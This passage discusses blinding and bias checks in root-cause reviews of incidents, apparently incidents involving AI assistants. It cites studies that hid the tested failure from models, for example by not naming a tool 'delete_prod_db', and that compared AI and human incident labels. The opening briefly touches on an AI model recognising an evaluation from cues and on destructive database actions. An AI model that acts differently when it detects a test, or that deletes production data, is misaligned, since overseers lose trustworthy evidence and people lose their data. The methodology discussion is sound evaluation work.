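A team can follow every step on paper and still reveal the suspected cause to the reviewer, easily through ticket titles and file names. To avoid the same problem in their tests, Wang and colleagues named no tool after the failure they were studying, because a name like "delete_prod_db" would have revealed to the model what they were looking for. A case manager can check for leaks by showing only the titles and file names to someone outside the review and asking what they think the cause was.

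An initial finding is worthless as a safeguard if the analyst wrote it after learning more. The times in the release log should reveal this, provided that a computer system records them and the analyst cannot edit them. The wording can also reveal it. If the first analyst's finding of August 4 had described some replies as coming from "before the update", that would have shown that the analyst already knew the dates. Initial findings that always match the final conclusion are also suspicious, because honest analysts sometimes favour the wrong cause at first, as the first analyst in the example did.

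Low confidence throughout is harder to interpret. An analyst who gives all six explanations 16% or 17% can never be badly wrong and can accept any later theory without appearing to change position. But the evidence may be that unclear, in which case more examiners should assess it, as Dror and colleagues suggest. The easy judgements can help distinguish these cases. The logs directly record whether the assistant opened entry 417, so an analyst who marks even that as uncertain is probably avoiding commitment.

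A second analyst who always agrees with the first may have seen the first analyst's answer. In work by Wang and colleagues, two AI models independently labelled 253 incidents on six points, and disagreed on at least one point in 134 of them. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents and agreed with the final root-cause label every time. Wang and colleagues don't report that the labels were hidden from the researcher. But when an AI model labelled 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause in only 55, or 76%. If the researcher had also had a 76% chance of agreeing on each incident, the chance of 30 agreements in a row would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two checks used different incidents and different kinds of reader, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.
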